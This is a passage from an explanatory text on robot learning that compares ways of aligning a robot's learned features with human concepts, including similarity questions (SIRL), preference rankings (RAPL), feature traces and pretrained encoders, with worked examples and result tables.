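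Such a probe needs labels for the missing fact, so somebody must already suspect that temperature, or tilt, matters. Designers can also use those labels to change the features. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes three ways to add safety labels to a robot with a world model: train a classifier on the frozen features, add the labels to the world model's own training, or train a second encoder on the labels alone. Only the last two can recover information that the camera recorded but the first encoder discarded. People can also shape an encoder without naming the fact that matters, by judging which of the robot's movements are alike.

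## Asking people which robot behaviours are alike

Asking users which of the robot's movements are alike also gives the encoder a training task, but the answers come from the users instead of the recording. Bobu and Peng argued for this kind of input because every proxy task relies on its designer's guess about what the features will capture. For example, someone who trains a robot to predict how a scene will change hopes the features will capture what limits the robot's movement.

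Designers used to write features by hand, as formulas for quantities such as the distance to a table. Bobu and Peng point out that designing an objective to make a network learn the right features also takes effort and expertise. In a later review, Bobu and colleagues write that "we now trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting proxy tasks". They add that proxy tasks deliberately avoid human supervision, so the features need not match the user's concepts. In the game catcher, the features learned through inverse dynamics captured what the player controls, as the task's designers intended, but left out the fruit.

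A designer can invent a proxy task once and use it on thousands of robots, whereas people have to spend time on every answer. The case for asking people therefore depends less on saving effort than on whether their answers lead to features that proxy tasks miss.

### A definition of aligned features

Bobu and colleagues' review proposes a measure of how well a robot's features match a person's. It assumes that people also reduce what they see to a few quantities when they judge a robot's behaviour. With φ_H for those quantities and φ_R for the robot's features, the alignment is

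ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(φ_R)

Here o_R is what the robot observes, o_H is what the person observes in the same situation, and the sum runs over all situations. F is a matrix that translates the robot's features into the person's quantities, dim(φ_R) is the number of robot features, and λ is the penalty for each feature.

The formula's first term is small when the features contain everything the person cares about, and its second term is small when they contain little else. The formula allows only linear translations so that the robot can learn the translation from few examples. Bobu and colleagues also want people to be able to understand the features, but they add no term for this, arguing that a robot that can translate its features into the person's quantities can also explain those features.

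Suppose the user with the mug cares about tilt, height and laptop distance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. There are only two situations, identical except that the laptop distance is 0 in one and 1 in the other. An encoder that records just tilt and height gives both situations the same features. The best translation then predicts a distance of 0.5 in both, for a total error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 0.0001, the value Bobu and colleagues use in their calculations, the alignment is −0.5002. An encoder with all three quantities scores −0.0003. The raw image, with 150,000 numbers, scores −15 even if a linear translation could recover all three quantities from it.

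This is stricter than sufficiency, which doesn't require the features to be easy to translate. Nobody can calculate it for a real person, because that would require observing φ_H directly and going through every situation. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to find the best features under their formula. Researchers can calculate it in simulation, where they decide what the simulated person cares about.

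### Two of three movements

In their experiments on similarity-based implicit representation learning (SIRL), Bobu and colleagues show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. They use three because people are better at comparing similarities than at deciding whether two things are similar in absolute terms. The person doesn't say which movement is best, so people with different preferences can help train the same encoder.

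Let A and B be the two movements the person picks and C the one left over. With d for the squared distance between two movements' features, the loss is

L = max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α) + max(0, d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α)

where α is a margin. Time-contrastive networks use the same kind of loss with a fixed anchor. Here A and B take turns as the anchor.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, the mug's route around the table (0 for left, 1 for right) and its tilt. Movement A goes left with the mug upright, at (0, 0). B goes right with the mug upright, at (1, 0), and C goes right with the mug tilted, at (1, 1). A user who worries about spills picks A and B as most alike. With α = 1, the loss is

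max(0, 1 − 2 + 1) + max(0, 1 − 1 + 1) = 1

If the encoder stops recording the route, d(A, B) falls to 0, the other two distances are 1, and the loss is 0. The loss also falls to 0 if the encoder keeps the route and doubles the scale of the tilt. The answer therefore makes tilt count for more than the route, but it doesn't force the encoder to discard the route.

In SimCLR, the designer decides which differences should matter little by choosing how to alter the images, whereas in SIRL the user decides, but only for differences between the movements in the question. If all three movements pass the laptop at the same distance, the answer doesn't show whether the laptop matters.

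### Simulated answers

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated robots:

| | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop | An arm with seven joints at a table, with a laptop and a person |
| Numbers describing one movement | 19 | 2,037 |
| What the simulated person cares about | Distances to the obstacles and the laptop, tilt | Height above the table, tilt, distances to the laptop and the person |

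The encoder reduced each movement to six numbers. To answer a question, the simulated person calculated the four true quantities for all three movements and picked the two movements with the closest values. The researchers trained encoders on 100 to 1,000 answers.

"SIRL: Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning" compares SIRL with a variational autoencoder, an encoder with random weights, and encoders trained on preferences. The preferences came from one, ten or fifty simulated people, and the total number of answers was the same as for SIRL.

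With enough answers, SIRL did best on both robots. Linear probes predicted the four quantities more accurately from its features, and reward models built on them predicted new preferences more accurately. On GridRobot, the number of answers made little difference to preference accuracy. On JacoRobot, the reward models did no better than chance with 100 answers, but SIRL began to outperform the other methods with more.

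The autoencoder did about as well as the other rivals on GridRobot but badly on JacoRobot. Bobu and colleagues suggest that reconstruction struggles with larger inputs with correlated values. The laptop's position is also only a few of the 97 numbers describing each moment on JacoRobot, so it may add little to the reconstruction loss, like a small object in an image. When the researchers recalculated the JacoRobot results for the later review using their alignment formula, the autoencoder's features were no better aligned than the raw input, or slightly worse.

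Training on preferences often gave worse features than random weights. Bobu and colleagues think these encoders learned features that happened to correlate with the training answers. Also, when 1,000 answers were split among fifty simulated people, there were only 20 for learning each person's preferences.

The simulations favour SIRL in one respect. The simulated person judged similarity by the same four quantities that the probes had to predict and that the test rewards were built from, so each answer gave direct information about what would be tested. Real people may forget a quantity or weigh it differently from one question to the next.

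### Ten people and two quantities

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. The researchers simplified the task to two quantities, the arm's height above the table and its distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions about movements of the simulated arm, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers. Each person then received a scenario, such as a kitchen where the arm should stay high above the table to avoid smoke, and answered 100 preference questions about it.

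The shared features predicted the two quantities about twice as well as features from random weights. They also gave more accurate reward models. The results were almost the same when the researchers tested the encoder on the preferences of a person left out of its training, so a new user may not need to answer any similarity questions.

The improvement in preference accuracy was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found that their judgments changed with the camera angle. Others struggled to weigh a difference in height against a difference in distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues conclude that similarity questions may not be entirely independent of preferences, since people may have to decide what matters more before they can answer.

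The researchers had also explained the two quantities to the participants, and write that they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. The study therefore shows that people can teach an encoder two concepts they have just learned. One of the main reasons for asking people was to uncover concepts that the designer hadn't thought of, and the study provides little evidence that similarity questions do this.

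The comparison with self-supervised learning is also limited. The simulations tested only one proxy task, reconstruction, and the user study compared SIRL only with random weights, which were the strongest realistic baseline in simulation. Inverse dynamics, forward prediction and frame order might have done better than the autoencoder. None of the experiments used images, so they don't show whether SIRL would beat a large pretrained image encoder.

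Bobu and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. A proxy task could remove many irrelevant features with little effort, and people's answers could then adjust the rest. Combining the two is difficult, and they leave open how to do it. Starting SIRL from the autoencoder's weights improved its preference predictions on GridRobot but worsened them on JacoRobot. Their review also cites Tucker, Zhou and Shah, who trained features on human demonstrations and proxy tasks together. These features were up to 60% better aligned with the human's than the raw input was.

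### Learning visual features from rankings

Tian and colleagues used people's judgments to train an encoder on camera images. Their method is called RAPL, for representation-aligned preference-based learning. A person ranks three videos of a robot by how well they like its behaviour. Training then moves the features of the second-best video closer to those of the best one than the features of the worst video are. If the feature distances from the best video are d₂ for the second-best and d₃ for the worst, the model's probability for this ranking is

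P = exp(−d₂) / (exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃))

With distances of 1 and 2, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the features to raise it.

To measure the distance between two videos, the program uses optimal transport, which matches their frames in the way that gives the lowest total difference in features. The matching ignores the order of the frames, so a video has almost no distance from the same video played backwards. But every frame still counts towards the distance. In the example of the two coffee deliveries, the moments with a tilted mug have no good match in the upright delivery, so they increase the distance even though both deliveries end the same way.

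After training the features, Tian and colleagues freeze them and reward the robot for behaviour that matches a demonstration the user likes. They tested this on the simulated arm whose user wanted it to push objects to the goal together. The policies received the exact state, so the methods differed only in the reward. With features trained on 150 rankings, the arm succeeded in about 70% of attempts, close to its success rate with the user's true reward. The other methods reached at most about 10% with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

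The next table extends the earlier comparison with R3M to other methods and scenes. The scores are again rank correlations with the user's own reward. In the cluttered scene, the user cared about the objects' shape but not their colour. The last column gives results for a different robot arm from the one in the training videos.

| What the reward was based on | Two objects | Cluttered scene | Two objects, different arm |
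|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Reward predicted directly from images | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Masked autoencoder | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Masked autoencoder, trained further on images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet labels | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The last four rows use the same matching method as RAPL, so the reward calculation can't explain their poor results. The second row used the same 150 rankings as RAPL to train a network that outputs a reward for each image. Tian and colleagues found that this network relied heavily on the parts of the image showing the robot arm and the background, while RAPL relied on the objects and the goal. Doubling the number of rankings improved the network's results only slightly. Part of RAPL's advantage over this network may come from the ten demonstrations that RAPL also uses to calculate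 its reward.

RAPL still reached about 58% success with 50 rankings and 45% with 25. These rankings came from a simulated user who never made mistakes.

### Cups, forks and a bag of crisps

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL on a real robot arm using human rankings. They first trained a policy for each of three jobs on 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing it. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, put a fork gently in a bowl without touching the tines, and hold a bag of crisps by its edges so the crisps wouldn't break.

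The user ranked behaviours 20 times for each job. The researchers trained RAPL on these answers, let it produce 200 further rankings by itself, and used those to adjust the policy. This saved a good deal of time, since collecting 200 rankings from a person takes about a day. The user then judged the robot's behaviour in 15 new arrangements of the objects. The table gives the share judged good:

| Source of the rankings used to adjust the policy | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
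|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward predicted directly, from 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reward predicted directly, from 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Features trained to match moments across demonstrations | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
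| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL did about as well overall as 100 human rankings, with a fifth of the human effort. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the table doesn't show that RAPL was better than the human rankings for the cup and the crisps. R3M's features made the robot's behaviour worse in two of the jobs. These results are stronger evidence against relying on proxy tasks alone than the SIRL study, because they cover several self-supervised encoders, real images and a person's own judgments.

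RAPL's features also depend more on a particular preference than SIRL's are meant to. Two videos count as similar if the user likes them about equally, even if for different reasons. If the current user cares only about spills, the rankings don't train the encoder to record the distance to the laptop, which may matter later. SIRL is designed to avoid this by having people judge similarity in general, but Tian and colleagues didn't compare the two methods.

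### Demonstrating or describing one feature

A user who knows which quantity is missing can teach it directly. Bobu and Peng and the later review both describe the *feature trace*, in which a person guides the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the user could hold the arm above the laptop and slowly move it away. Each moment should have a lower feature value than the ones before it. A trace with 20 recorded moments gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs for training a network, and the user never has to estimate a distance.

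The network's output becomes a new feature alongside the existing ones. Bobu and Peng report that this led to more reliable rewards with far less human effort. In the experiments the review describes, learned sets of features had about a third of the alignment error of the raw input, but noisy ones had about as much error as the raw input. In its recalculated results, the review attributes noisier features to inexperienced users and to training in a simulator that doesn't exactly match the real robot.

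Traces and similarity questions have opposite strengths. Traces let the user add a quantity the designer never considered, and the user knows what the new feature means. But the user has to identify each quantity and teach it separately, and some are hard to demonstrate. For example, a person may dislike how a robot hands over a cup but be unable to say what is wrong with the movement.

Instructing a robot in words can take less effort than moving its arm. In language-guided abstraction, a language model uses a written instruction to decide which parts of a scene matter, so the robot can ignore the rest. If the instruction is "Keep the mug away from the laptop", for example, the two objects and the relation between them matter, but the tablecloth doesn't. Bobu and Peng describe a related approach to teaching a robot to move expressively. Its designers chose three dimensions that psychologists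 use to describe emotions (valence, arousal and dominance), and the robot places words such as "happy" or "sad" along them. What people teach it about one emotion therefore also helps it express others.

As with the stated reasons in Hwang and colleagues' method, a description can't add information that a frozen encoder has lost.

### Choosing from features that already exist

Someone who favours large pretrained encoders could reply that this is rarely a problem, because an encoder trained on millions of varied images may already capture tilt, distance, colour and much else. The user would then only need to indicate which of these matter, and designers could keep their proxy tasks as they are.

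RAPL's design supports this reply. Tian and colleagues trained only the last linear layer of a network that had already learned from ImageNet's labels, so this layer couldn't recover anything that the earlier layers had lost. Yet the correlation with the user's reward rose from −0.09 with the ordinary ImageNet features to 0.59. The pretrained network must have contained much of the relevant information, but its feature distance gave too much weight to other things.

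*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar evidence from outside robotics, where image networks were compared with people's judgments of similarity. In one comparison, most of the networks agreed poorly with people at first, but a linear transformation learned from the judgments could remove most of the disagreement. F performs this kind of translation in the alignment formula.

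However, these judgments were about pictures, not a robot's movements. Sucholutsky and colleagues also report that better alignment doesn't always improve performance. In one set of experiments, networks highly aligned with people and networks highly misaligned with them could both learn new tasks from fewer examples than networks in between. More accurate object recognition networks often agree less with people's judgments, so making an encoder better at its training task won't necessarily make it more aligned.

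The reply also fails when the features lack the necessary information. The catcher encoder had lost most of the fruit's position, and the features of the world model trained on colour images often didn't capture whether the wax was too hot, so choosing among their features would not have solved either problem. The reply is most plausible for broad encoders that keep a lot of detail, and least plausible for small encoders trained on one robot's recordings with a task that rewards discarding information.

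Feature selection can go wrong even when the encoder already contains the necessary information. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, the direct reward model also trained only the last layer of the same network, on the same 150 rankings, but it still relied on the arm and the background. The questions people are asked and the way the program uses their answers therefore matter, even if the encoder needs no new information. Bobu and Peng note that an encoder trained for many jobs will contain features that a given job doesn't need, and suggest an interface where the user marks the relevant ones.

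A robot would also have to notice when no selection of its current features will work. Bobu and Peng describe programs that estimate how well any reward built on those features could explain a person's input. If none explains it well, the robot can ask the person to teach it a new feature. But a careless user's input can be just as hard to explain, even when no feature is missing. With many features to choose from, the robot may also find a wrong explanation that fits every answer, as when the upright paths were all low and height seemed to explain the user's choices. To discover that tilt is missing, it would have to ask about a low path with the mug tilted and a high one with the mug upright.
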